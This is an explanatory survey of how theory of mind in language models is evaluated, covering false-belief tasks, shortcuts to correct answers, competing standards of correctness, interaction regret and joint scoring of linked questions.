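# Evaluating how language models reason about other minds, beyond the final answer

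## What a correct answer about another mind leaves unmeasured

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The term dates from 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in the title of a paper whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Developmental psychologists then asked the same question about children, and more recently computer scientists have asked it about large language models. These models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

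Most evaluators give the model a short story, ask what a character will do or think, and compare the reply with an answer key. This yields final-answer accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, regardless of its reasoning. This measure is easy to obtain and compare, but it does not detect when a model correctly predicts what a person will do while misrepresenting what that person knows.

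### The false-belief tasks

The standard test is the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave it its best-known form, called the unexpected-transfer or Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks a child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Young children tend to name the box, where the marble really is. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025), children come to understand at around age four that someone may look for an object where she wrongly believes it to be.

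In the unexpected-contents task, or Smarties task, a character finds a container with a misleading label. In a version that researchers have used with language models, a bag labeled "chocolate" is full of popcorn. Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, so when she reads the label she believes the bag holds chocolate. Her belief is false from the start, without anyone moving the contents.

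Belief order is how deeply beliefs are nested. "Bob believes X" is first-order, and "Bob believes Alice believes X" is second-order. Perner and Wimmer tested second-order belief in 1985 with a story about an ice-cream van. John and Mary both hear that the van will stay in the park. After Mary goes home, the driver tells John that he is leaving for the church. He then meets Mary and tells her too, without John's knowledge. Children had to say where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, and six- and seven-year-olds could give the correct answer, the park.

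The test makes Sally's belief false because a child could otherwise answer by reporting where the marble is, without considering Sally at all. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites two conditions for a valid task: the mental state in question must differ from the test-taker's own, and no easier process may account for success. A false belief meets the first condition, but the second is much harder to guarantee.

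### Alice, Bob and the ball

Alice puts a ball in a box. Bob sees this and leaves. Alice then moves the ball to a basket. The story is short enough that we can list every belief that matters.

| What is at issue | Correct value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ball is | basket | Alice moved it |
| Where Alice believes it is | basket | She moved it herself |
| Where Bob believes it is | box | He last saw it there |
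| Where Bob believes Alice believes it is | box | He saw her put it there and knows of no move |
| Where Alice believes Bob believes it is | box | She moved it after he left, assuming she noticed him go |

Suppose a model answers that Bob will look in the box, and also states that Bob believes that Alice believes the ball is in the basket. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to motivate a benchmark that scores the beliefs of all the relevant characters in a story. The case is an illustration, not logged output from a named model.

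"Box" is right because Bob did not see the move. The second statement is wrong for the same reason. Bob would need some ground for thinking that Alice believes the ball is in the basket, such as having watched the move or heard about it, and the story gives him none. Together, the two statements describe a Bob who thinks the ball is in the box and that Alice is mistaken about it. Those beliefs are logically consistent, so checking whether the two statements contradict each other would not catch the error. The model most likely copied Alice's actual belief into Bob's picture of her. De Haan and colleagues saw something close to this in grok-3-mini, which merged the knowledge of two characters in one Sally-Anne story and so got the answer wrong.

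In the Alice and Bob case, the model's mistake doesn't affect the answer when the only question is where Bob will look. It would matter if Bob asked Alice to fetch the ball. On the correct account he would expect her to walk to the box, but on the model's account he would expect her to go to the basket and might well correct her before she set off.

Models today often write some text before they answer, which seems to offer a way to catch such slips. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user instructs a model to write intermediate steps first; adding "let's think step by step" to the question can be enough. Developers train reasoning models to write a long reasoning trace, which is the text between the question and the answer. For Alice and Bob, the trace might list who was in the room at each moment, which would be very helpful if it reliably recorded how the model arrived at "box".

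### Reaching "box" without Bob

The story of Alice and Bob is the Sally-Anne test with new names. That test almost certainly appears many times in the training data of a model trained on much of the internet, so the model can answer from the familiar plot. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the ChatGPT of that year. Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves, and Michal moves the ring to box B. ChatGPT correctly answered that Natalie would look in box A. When the story was changed so that Natalie never left the room, ChatGPT still answered box A, explaining that she "did not witness" the move.

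De Haan and colleagues found that several current models still identify the plot in their reasoning, with phrases like "classic false belief task", and that one of them then answered wrongly. In that story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu comes home. Claude's reasoning summary named the classic task and said Adu would look on the chest, although Adu would presumably notice on walking in that the flower was gone. De Haan and colleagues doubt that recall is the explanation. They think the model failed because the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who can picture the room, and they argue that pattern-matching to one famous test would not explain why the same models also do well on sarcasm, white lies and double bluffs. That seems a fair argument against recall as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether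 a single correct answer of "box" came from recall.

A model can also rely on a surface cue. In Alice and Bob's story, the box is the first location named, so a model could answer "box" by following the rule "name the first location". *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) presents an early dataset with four questions per story: where the object was at the beginning, where it is now, where Sally will look, and where Anne thinks Sally will look. On a plain false-belief story, the rule matches the answer key on three of the four, missing only where the object is now. It also does better than the model in the running example, because it would answer "box" for Bob's belief about Alice's belief too. Across all of the dataset's story types, the rule gets only six of twelve answers right, because in some stories Sally knows about the move. A test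 that asked only the two belief questions, and only about plain false-belief stories, would not detect that a model was using the rule.

A model can reach the correct answer through general knowledge as well as through cues in the wording. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine Anne leaving her fork in the kitchen and Sally moving it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually kept there.

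A model can also answer correctly by guessing. When a story has two containers, a random guess is right half the time. Guessing cannot produce a high score over hundreds of stories, but it matters for small tests. De Haan and colleagues used three Sally-Anne stories at each belief order, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, though they also graded the reasoning, which a guess doesn't provide. If some answers are more frequent than others, a model can do better than random guessing by always giving the most frequent one. Shapira and colleagues calculated that this strategy scores 56% on ToMi, a widely used dataset from 2019. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 70%, only 14 points higher.

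Hu and colleagues compare this problem to the mirror test, which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches its own head. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for animals. Similarly, the correct answer "box" could come from a model that tracks Bob's beliefs or from any of several simpler procedures.

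### How question answering became the standard

In the mid-2010s, Facebook researchers released bAbI, a set of toy reasoning tasks with stories like "Mary went to the bathroom. Mary travelled to the office. Where is Mary?" In 2017, Erin Grant and colleagues wrote an early false-belief version, with one first-order question per task. Nematzadeh and colleagues objected that one correct answer does not guarantee that a model understands the state of the world. They noted that psychologists ask children control questions for this reason, so they wrote four questions and three types of story: Sally sees Anne move an object, Sally misses the move, or Sally misses it but later finds out without Anne knowing.

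Nematzadeh and colleagues tested four neural networks that long predate today's language models, and counted a network as successful only above 95% accuracy. All four reached 100% when each story stood alone. When several stories ran together, as in bAbI, the best reached 94.3%, and it dropped to 76.8% when the text also included random irrelevant sentences. Shrinking one network's memory from fifty sentences to ten raised its accuracy on the hardest combination, Sally's belief in a false-belief story, from 5.1% to 97.5%. This happened because the smaller memory held at most two stories and so excluded most of the distracting material, not because the network had become better at reasoning about beliefs. The researchers warned that good performance on such toy tasks is not sufficient evidence of reasoning.

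Le and colleagues followed with ToMi in 2019. They thought that stories from rigid templates made for a flawed evaluation, so they balanced the story types, inserted distracting sentences and generated every type of question for every story. Sclar and colleagues still found similar weaknesses in ToMi in 2023. A model's overall score can also hide a much lower score on the false-belief questions, which ToMi was built to test. Shapira and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 scored 70% overall and 46% on those questions.

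Story-based tests spread anyway, because templates can produce thousands of stories with answer keys and a program can mark the replies. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-olds. The claim was easy to state and to attack, and many new benchmarks followed. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that story-based tests were still common. They write that the format of ToMBench, a large multiple-choice benchmark from 2024, keeps subjective judgement out of the marking but makes it hard to determine whether a model understood the question.

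The classic Sally-Anne task no longer separates strong models. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude (with and without reasoning enabled) all got full marks on both the first-order and second-order versions. Benchmark designers have mostly responded with harder material. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) lists longer chains of events, more agents, dialogue and multimodal inputs. Harder stories lower scores and may defeat some shortcuts, but they don't show how a model reached the answers it still gets right.

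### What else an evaluator can examine

Besides the final answer, an evaluation can examine the beliefs a model states, how its answers relate to one another, the reasoning trace it writes, and the computation inside it. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The direct approach is to ask the model what the characters believe. A belief attribution is a statement that a character holds a certain belief at a certain point in the story, for example that Bob believes the ball is in the box after the move. The evaluator scores these statements against reference beliefs written by annotators. In the Alice and Bob story, this finds the error. The scores are good evidence of what the model can report when asked, but weaker evidence of how it reached the answer "box", because it may never have used the belief it reports.

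Comparing a model's answers with one another gives evidence of whether one stable account of the story could lie behind them all. A consistent model gives compatible answers when an evaluator rewords the question about Bob or asks it later in the conversation. Coherence means that the model's predictions agree with its inferences. If it predicts from Bob's belief that he will go to the box, it should also infer from his going to the box that he believes the ball is there. An evaluator can check much of this without any reference beliefs. But a model with a stable misunderstanding passes these checks, and a model that always names the first location may pass them too.

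A trace can show the step at which an account went wrong. ChatGPT's remark that Natalie did not witness the move is more informative than the answer "box A" alone, because anyone can check it against the story and see that it is false. But traces are often incomplete. De Haan and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models do not always write out their true reasoning, and some companies show users only a summary. GPT-5's summaries left out so much that the researchers had to ask the model for its reasons afterwards. A model's later explanation is separate from its trace and can be unreliable. In one of their stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it himself and then reads the label, "nike shoes". Claude, with its reasoning switched off, answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes and confidently justified this. When asked "Why?", it reversed its answer and justified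 the opposite just as fluently. Evaluations therefore need separate tests of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can study its computation by training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information off the model's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2024 by Zhu and colleagues on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which probes could separately recover what the protagonist believed (Bob's box) and what the all-knowing reader knew (the basket). This does not show that the model uses the information when it answers. Shortcuts are a danger here too. To guard against them, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) builds every story so that a model cannot get the right answer by copying,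 favouring the latest location or recognising a standard plot. Outside evaluators of a closed model such as GPT-5 do not have the weights that this kind of work needs, so they must work from what the model writes.

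## Deciding what counts as correct reasoning

An evaluator needs a standard of correctness to grade what a model writes about Bob. In the story of Alice, Bob and the ball, the choice of standard hardly matters, because any sensible one gives "box". Now suppose that Bob still leaves before Alice moves the ball from the box to the basket, but he knows that she usually tidies balls into the basket. Where does he believe the ball is?

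A model might reason that Bob last saw the ball in the box and knows of no move, so he believes it is still there. It might instead reason that Bob missed the move but knows Alice's habit, so he expects the ball to be in the basket by now. Both reasoning traces are accurate about the story, but whether both are correct depends on which of six standards the evaluator adopts.

| Standard | What the evaluator compares | What a good score supports |
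|---|---|---|
| The story's evidence | Stated beliefs with what each character saw, heard or could infer | The model can work out what follows from texts like these |
| A normative model of inference | Stated beliefs with those of an ideal reasoner | The model reasons well, given the assumptions built into the ideal reasoner |
| Human judgements | The model's answers with people's answers | The model can predict how people respond to similar items |
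| Human mental processes | The model's route to an answer with people's route | The model will probably succeed and fail on new cases where people do |
| Internal coherence | The model's answers with one another | One account of the story, true or false, could lie behind the answers |
| Success in interaction | The results of the model's actions with the best available results | The model can deal with partners like those in the test |

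### What Bob's evidence supports

Most designers of story-based benchmarks use the first standard. They work out the answer key from who was in the room, as Nematzadeh and colleagues did, and anyone can check the key against the text. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) objects that such benchmarks assume the text contains everything needed to find a single correct answer. The tidying story doesn't fit that assumption. If the evaluator accepts only one belief as correct, using the rule that characters believe what they last saw, the "box" trace passes and the "basket" trace fails, even though the "basket" trace took more of the story into account.

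Changing the key to "basket" would be worse. The ball really is in the basket, so the item would no longer meet de Haan and colleagues' first condition, and a model could get full marks while ignoring Bob.

The evaluator could instead permit a set of beliefs and accept either answer (see the section on scoring belief states). Both traces would then pass, but in a story with two containers, so would every other answer. The evaluator therefore also needs to specify which grounds are acceptable for each belief. For example, "basket" is acceptable if the model derives it from Alice's habit, but not if the model derives it from where the ball is. The evaluator can distinguish these cases only by reading the trace.

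A normative model assigns probabilities to the two beliefs. The best-known is Bayesian inverse planning, developed by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and others. It assumes that people act sensibly on their beliefs and desires, and infers from their actions the beliefs and desires that best explain them. For Bob, we only need to work out what a reasonable person who knew what Bob knows would expect. Let *t* be Bob's probability that Alice has tidied up since he left, and suppose that when she tidies, the ball ends up in the basket 80% of the time. Bob should then give the basket a probability of 0.8 × *t*.

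If Bob has been away for ten minutes and puts *t* at 0.5, the basket has a probability of 0.4 and the box 0.6. If he has been away all day and puts *t* at 0.95, the basket rises to 0.76. The answer flips at *t* = 0.625, and the story doesn't specify how long he was gone. The 80% is also open to dispute. Bob watched Alice put this ball in the box, which suggests that she may not be following her habit today. If he lowers the figure to 50%, the basket can never be more likely than the box. A good score on this standard shows that the model reasons well under assumptions the evaluator chose, but those assumptions are written down, so others can challenge them.

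The evaluator also has to say what the 0.6 refers to. It could be Bob's own confidence, in which case he tries the box first and isn't surprised to find it empty. Or Bob could be certain, and the 0.6 reflects our uncertainty about which of two beliefs he holds. The sentence "Bob probably thinks it's in the box" in a trace could mean either.

### Matching people's answers, or how people reach them

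An evaluator can ask people what they think Bob believes instead of calculating what he should believe. Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over whether language models "have" theory of mind comes from confusing this standard with a more demanding one. They describe theory of mind as a mapping from an observed action, A, to the mental state behind it, M. People get from A to M by some process *f*, and a model gets from A to its own output, M′, by some process *f*′. Matching behaviour requires only that M = M′, while the more demanding standard, matching computation, requires that *f* = *f*′.

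A researcher who says that a model has theory of mind may therefore be making any of three increasingly strong claims. The first is that the model gives the same answers as people, and the second is that it uses the same computations. The third is that those computations also work like a theory, meaning a model of how minds produce actions that can be run in reverse to infer mental states from actions. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between matching answers and matching computations with a program that adds every multiplication problem it gets wrong to a lookup table. Its score keeps improving, but it never learns to multiply. They worry that something similar may happen with closed models, because developers may keep updating them on published test items. In their reading of the literature, favourable results mostly show that models' answers match people's, while unfavourable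 results mostly come from altered stories meant to expose a different computation, so both sides can be right.

Human answers are an imperfect standard for correct reasoning, because people make mistakes. In one altered version of the popcorn story, the bag is transparent, so Sam should see the popcorn whatever the label says. When Strachan and colleagues tested people in 2024, people also did worse on such alterations, which researchers had assumed they would find trivial, though the models did worse still. An evaluator has to count some of these human errors as matches when testing whether a model resembles people, but should not when testing whether it tracks Sam's evidence.

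Hu and colleagues favour matching computation. They argue that evaluators should test the general process because nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They cite AGENT, a benchmark that lets evaluators train a model on scenes where an agent saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then test it on scenes where the agent goes through a hole in a barrier. A model that succeeds has probably learned something about saving effort, rather than just something about bridges. However, psychologists don't agree on what *f* is. Besides inverse planning, Hu and colleagues list simulation, in which people imagine making the decision themselves, and direct mapping from visible features to mental states, without saying which is right. Evaluators can therefore test a model against a particular account of human reasoning, but can't yet show that it reasons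 as people do.

Suppose that twenty people read the tidying story, and that twelve answer "box" and eight answer "basket". If the evaluator takes a majority vote, the "basket" trace fails, as it did under a single reference belief. If the evaluator compares distributions, a model asked many times should answer "box" about 60% of the time, and one that always answers "box" does not match the human split. With only twenty people, the 95% margin of error on that 60% is about 21 percentage points either way, so the wider population could be evenly divided or could favour "basket".

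| Standard | "Box", from what Bob last saw | "Basket", from Alice's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference belief, "box" | Correct | Wrong |
| Permitted set with grounds | Correct | Correct |
| Probability model, *t* = 0.5 | Favoured, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability model, *t* = 0.95 | 0.24 | Favoured, 0.76 |
| Panel, majority vote | Correct | Wrong |
| Panel, share of answers | Matches 60% of people | Matches 40% of people |

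However, the panel judged only the answers. To judge the traces, the twenty people would have to read them, and some who chose the box might well find the argument from Alice's habit equally reasonable.

### Deciding to think about minds at all

In all of these comparisons, the question tells the model to consider Bob's belief, but in ordinary life nobody gives such an instruction. Wagner and colleagues divide theory of mind into two steps. A reasoner first decides whether to think about other minds and how many levels deep to go, which they call the depth of mentalizing, and then infers the beliefs at that depth. They distinguish three errors: bringing in other minds when the task doesn't require it, going less deep than the task requires, and choosing the right depth but inferring the wrong beliefs. They argue that existing benchmarks test almost only for the third.

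For evidence, they took 100 random questions from each of two benchmarks: HiToM, whose stories resemble the Sally-Anne test and whose questions go up to fourth-order beliefs, and FANToM, which uses conversations that characters join and leave. They asked three OpenAI models to state the belief order that each question required, without answering it. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o was right on 100% of the HiToM questions and 92% of the FANToM questions. GPT-3.5-turbo was right on only 45% and 53%, but its published accuracy at answering the questions was lower still, at 31.5% and 10.1%. The scores were the same whether or not the models saw the story, so the wording of the question was enough to identify the order.

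This is good evidence about the benchmarks but weaker evidence about the models. The prompt told the models to count only the beliefs that a question mentions explicitly, which is close to counting the word "thinks". A model could do that perfectly and still miss that the answer to "Should I tell Bob anything before he fetches the ball?" depends on what Bob knows, because the question doesn't mention his beliefs. Wagner and colleagues also concede that a model may name the right depth and then reason to a shallower one. The models are old, but the criticism of question wording applies whichever model is tested.

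They add that the right depth of reasoning is not always well defined. Partners who share a goal can often cooperate with very little reasoning about each other, whereas a competitor who reasons too shallowly may miss a deception. Someone who looks for hidden motives in a cooperative partner can come to believe in a threat that isn't there. They therefore want benchmarks in which the model takes part in an interaction and evaluators examine the distribution of depths it uses.

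### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that models should be judged by their success in interaction. They call the ability to predict another agent literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to that agent functional theory of mind. They argue that evaluators cannot assume a language model that predicts an opponent will use the prediction, as we normally assume a person would, and that most benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only prediction. A high prediction score is evidence about behaviour only if the model's reasoning is self-consistent. This is also the argument for testing coherence, which a later section covers.

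They define literal loss broadly, as any measure of distance between what the other agent did and what the model predicted, whether the prediction concerns actions or the beliefs behind them. Functional regret is the reward the best possible player would have earned against this partner minus the reward the model earned, summed over all rounds: Σ(*r\** − *r*).

Riemer and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who plays the same move 100 times in a row. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response earns 1 per round, while a player who chooses evenly among the three moves averages 0, so its regret is 1 per round. They also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had acted on its own predictions.

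| Player | Predictions correct | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted the partner almost perfectly but played little better than at random. Both Llama 2 and Mixtral date from 2023. The reasoning model in the last row, which Riemer and colleagues tested separately, played very well but predicted poorly. It played worse against a partner who responded to its moves, with its regret in the same game rising to 0.906. Because a model can be good at predicting a partner and bad at adapting to it, or the reverse, an evaluator who measures one ability cannot infer the other.

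It is less clear whether the regret measures reasoning about minds. In a further test, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B which move its partner was about to make. Its regret was still 0.238 per round, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising reward, and the simple program did better than either. The model had nothing left to infer about its partner, so the remaining regret came from difficulty using the payoffs and a long record of past rounds, as Riemer and colleagues acknowledge. A model can therefore score poorly in interaction even when it understands its partner well.

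They also consider how a game theorist could defend the even mix of moves, which no opponent can exploit. They reply that this strategy guards against the worst possible opponent, whereas assistants mostly deal with people who are not trying to beat them. Another objection is that fine-tuning would easily fix the problem in such simple games, but they reply that this would not make prediction scores any better as evidence of behaviour. They grant that prediction may be enough when a system only informs a human's decision. This suggests that "broken" is too strong, since a tool that identifies what a pupil has misunderstood is useful to a teacher even if it would teach badly.

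*Agentic Large Language Models* later described this distinction as a "knowing-doing gap". For *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks in a simulated household where agents have private information and can send only a few messages. They dealt with part of the difficulty above by running each task with all secrets revealed and discarding it if the agents still failed. On the harder half of the tasks, a Gemini Pro model completed 6.7% of attempts but passed 63.3% of the checks on what its teammates knew, while GPT-5.4 completed 3.3% and passed 44.2%. On the standard half, the gap reversed for Gemini Pro, which completed 39.2% of attempts and passed 27.5% of the checks, and disappeared for GPT-5.4, which scored 17.5% on both. The program that wrote the harder tasks worked mostly from examples that strong models had failed to complete, so some of the gap on those tasks comes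 from how they were selected. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark drawn from failures of multi-agent systems, cautions that some breakdowns in coordination come from faulty protocols, tools or system design rather than from mistakes about a partner's beliefs.

In the tidying story, interaction can settle which reasoning trace is better when the text leaves this open. Suppose a model in the room can message Bob that the ball has moved. Sending the message takes 30 seconds, and Bob loses a minute if he looks in the wrong place first. The message is worth sending if the probability that he tries the box first is above one half. After ten minutes away, that probability is 0.6, so the model should send the message, and the "box" trace leads to the better action. After a whole day it is 0.24, so the model should not send it, and the "basket" trace leads to the better action.

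### Declaring the standard in advance

Readers can interpret a score only if they know which standard produced it. In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) propose a short form for authors to publish with a benchmark or evaluation. They draw on Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who held that validity is a property of the argument from a score to a conclusion, not of the test itself. That argument has three steps: from responses to a score, from the sampled items to the wider set of tasks they represent, and from those tasks to behaviour outside the test.

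The card has four parts. Authors first name the theory they rely on and the components it divides the ability into. Second, they state which of those components the test exercises. Third, they describe the task, including the prompt, response format and scoring rule. Finally, they explain how performance counts as evidence for the components tested, and the limits of that inference.

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues filled in a card for Kosinski's false-belief tests. They divide theory of mind into a cognitive part, which concerns beliefs, and an affective part, which concerns emotions, and note that the original paper did not state its components explicitly. The tests cover only the cognitive part. A model solves a scenario only if it answers every question about it correctly, including the control questions. The limitations they list include the short text format and the origin of false-belief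 tasks in research on Western populations. Based on this card, a high score is evidence that a model can track beliefs in short stories, but it leaves open whether the model understands how the characters feel.

For the tidying story, a useful card would record whether Bob's beliefs include what he could infer from habit, whether the scorer accepts one answer or several, and whether the trace counts towards the score. Filling in the card doesn't ensure that these choices are good ones. Its designers accept that two people may fill in the same card differently, but argue that this at least makes the disagreement visible. The card also has no line for how much human annotators agreed, and evaluators who rely on human labels would benefit from adding one.

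### Objections to marking the reasoning

Several valid lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so there may be no single correct one. One person reaches "box" by listing what Bob saw, and another by imagining having left the room. This is a serious problem for an evaluator who compares traces step by step with a reference solution, but a much smaller one for an evaluator who checks whether the story supports each stated belief, since both lines of reasoning pass. If a language model does the checking, its reliability is a separate question.

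Riemer and colleagues argue that we should define an ability by the problem it solves, whatever the method. An agent can adapt perfectly to a partner without any explicit model of the partner's mind. Hu and colleagues disagree, because two methods that give the same answer on every tested case may differ on the next one. The right view depends on the purpose. Someone deploying an assistant for a narrow, well-tested task has reason to follow Riemer and colleagues, while someone who wants to predict behaviour in untested situations needs to know something about the method.

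People often answer questions about other minds without explicit steps, and psychologists still debate whether people attribute mental states automatically. A short answer from a model is therefore not evidence of bad reasoning. Requiring steps can also change the ability being tested. In rock-paper-scissors, Mixtral predicted its partner's move with 96.7% accuracy when Riemer and colleagues read the prediction directly from the model's next-word probabilities, but its accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, when they used chain-of-thought prompting.

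The evidence on whether reasoning helps newer models is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than comparable non-reasoning models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks, and that pushing o3 and o4-mini to reason for longer lowered their scores. Yet chain-of-thought prompting helped the non-reasoning models, and de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes performance more robust. An evaluator can reasonably score the beliefs a model states, but should not deduct marks for steps it leaves out, and should also report accuracy when the model is not told to write out its reasoning.

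Disagreement among annotators is harder to deal with, because Bob exists only in a few sentences, and once careful readers have used everything in them, no further fact can settle what he believes. Even the labels of published benchmarks are open to argument. One FANToM question is about what a character believes about how another "overcomes the challenge of dealing with" something. The benchmark classifies it as first-order, but Wagner and colleagues think second-order is also reasonable, because "dealing" implies an intention. Other FANToM questions are about a character's belief on a matter where, according to the answer key, the character has no belief. Wagner and colleagues do not measure how many readers would agree with them.

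Agreement is simple to measure. In the invented panel, 188 of the 380 ordered pairs of people gave the same answer, so agreement was 49%, no better than if everyone had tossed a coin. On the plain story, a panel that split nineteen to one would have 90% agreement. The average over the two stories would be about 70%, which is not close to the agreement on either story, so evaluators should report agreement for each item.

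A low figure may mean that the annotators were careless, read the question differently, or filled a gap in the story differently. The evaluator can find out which by asking for their reasons and then adding the missing detail to the story. If the story said that Bob was away for ten seconds, most of the eight who chose the basket would presumably switch to the box. If they didn't, the disagreement would be about how people form beliefs, and the evaluator would have to accept both answers or drop the item.

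## Asking linked questions about the same story

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as correct, the simplest way to examine the reasoning behind the answer "box" is to ask more questions about the same story. In the plain story, where Bob doesn't know that Alice tidied, the evaluator can ask five questions, starting with what Bob saw and ending with whether he acted sensibly.

| Link | Question | Correct answer |
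|---|---|---|
| Perception | Did Bob see Alice move the ball? | No |
| Knowledge | Does Bob know where the ball is now? | No |
| Belief | Where does Bob believe the ball is? | In the box |
| Behaviour | Where will Bob look first? | In the box |
| Judgement | Bob looked in the box. Was that reasonable? | Yes |

A program can mark all five answers and show when a model gets the fourth right but the third wrong. These questions go from perception towards action. A later section covers a separate test, in which the model infers the belief from the action.

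### From seeing to believing

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, added perception questions to two existing benchmarks by labelling who perceived each sentence in ToMi's stories and each remark in FANToM's conversations. They then asked eight models, all from 2023 and 2024, to list the perceivers, to answer the benchmarks' belief questions unaided, and to answer them again with the correct list supplied. For five of the models, they also deleted everything the character had not perceived and then asked the belief questions. Four of the models scored as follows on ToMi's false-belief stories.

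| Model | Listing perceivers | Belief, unaided | Belief, correct list supplied | Belief, unperceived sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 90.4% | 86.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0% | 78.0% | 72.3% | 99.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6% | 27.7% | 38.4% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 32.0% | 98.0% |

Claude 3 Sonnet mostly identified who had seen what, but it got most beliefs wrong even when given the correct list, so its main difficulty came after perception. Jung and colleagues attribute such failures to weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information, because scores rose sharply once they deleted what the character had missed. But the deletion also removes the need to separate what the character believes from what is true. With the move gone from Alice and Bob's story, a model can answer "box" by reporting where the ball is.

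Llama 3 70B's 48-point drop is harder to explain, since a correct hint should not lower a model's score that much. The format may have contributed, because the hint replaced the prose story with a structured list of sentences and names.

The perception scores also overstate the models' ability somewhat, because they average over every sentence. In FANToM's false-belief conversations, GPT-4o labelled 97.7% of remarks correctly. These conversations average about 23 remarks, so GPT-4o made roughly one error in every two conversations, and that error could fall on the one remark that matters. An evaluator should score the decisive sentence separately, which for Bob is the one in which Alice moves the ball.

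### Joint and conditional accuracy

Linked questions are useful only if the evaluator scores them story by story. Joint accuracy is the share of stories on which the model gets all the linked questions right. Conditional accuracy is the model's accuracy on a later question, counting only the stories where it got the earlier one right.

Suppose a model answers one belief question and one behaviour question about each of 100 stories, and gets 90 of the belief questions and 60 of the behaviour questions right. At most ten of the 60 correct behaviour answers can come from the ten stories where it got the belief wrong, so it answered both questions correctly on between 50 and 60 stories.

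| | Smallest overlap | No relationship | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 54 | 60 |
| Only belief right | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Only behaviour right | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Behaviour accuracy when belief is right | 55.6% | 60% | 66.7% |
| Behaviour accuracy when belief is wrong | 100% | 60% | 0% |

A model that always predicts correctly when it gets the belief wrong can have the same two averages as a model that never does. In the middle column, the model predicts equally well whether or not it gets the belief right. So the averages do not show how often the model used a correct belief. Joint accuracy sets only an upper limit on how often it did, because some correct predictions may be lucky guesses.

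*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) applies joint scoring to conversations. In one example, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model is then asked six types of question about this fact. Two ask what breed Kailey would think the dog is, one open-ended and one with two options. Two ask for lists, one of everyone who can answer the question about the breed and one of everyone who knows the fact. The last two are yes-or-no versions of the list questions, asked about each character in turn.

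All six question types depend on who heard Linda. Kim and colleagues describe a model that gets some right and others wrong as having "illusory" theory of mind. Their strictest score, ALL\*, requires correct answers to all six types, while the ALL score leaves out the open question. The thirteen models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, fell short of people by more than 70% on average. One model they fine-tuned on the benchmark beat people on individual question types but still did significantly worse when it had to get the whole set right. The comparison slightly favours people, who answered only three types because the researchers considered the yes-or-no questions redundant for them.

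A low joint score can also exaggerate a weakness. If a model gets each of five questions right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. At 95% per question, it gets all five right 77% of the time, so a 15-point difference on single questions becomes a difference of about 45 points on the joint score.

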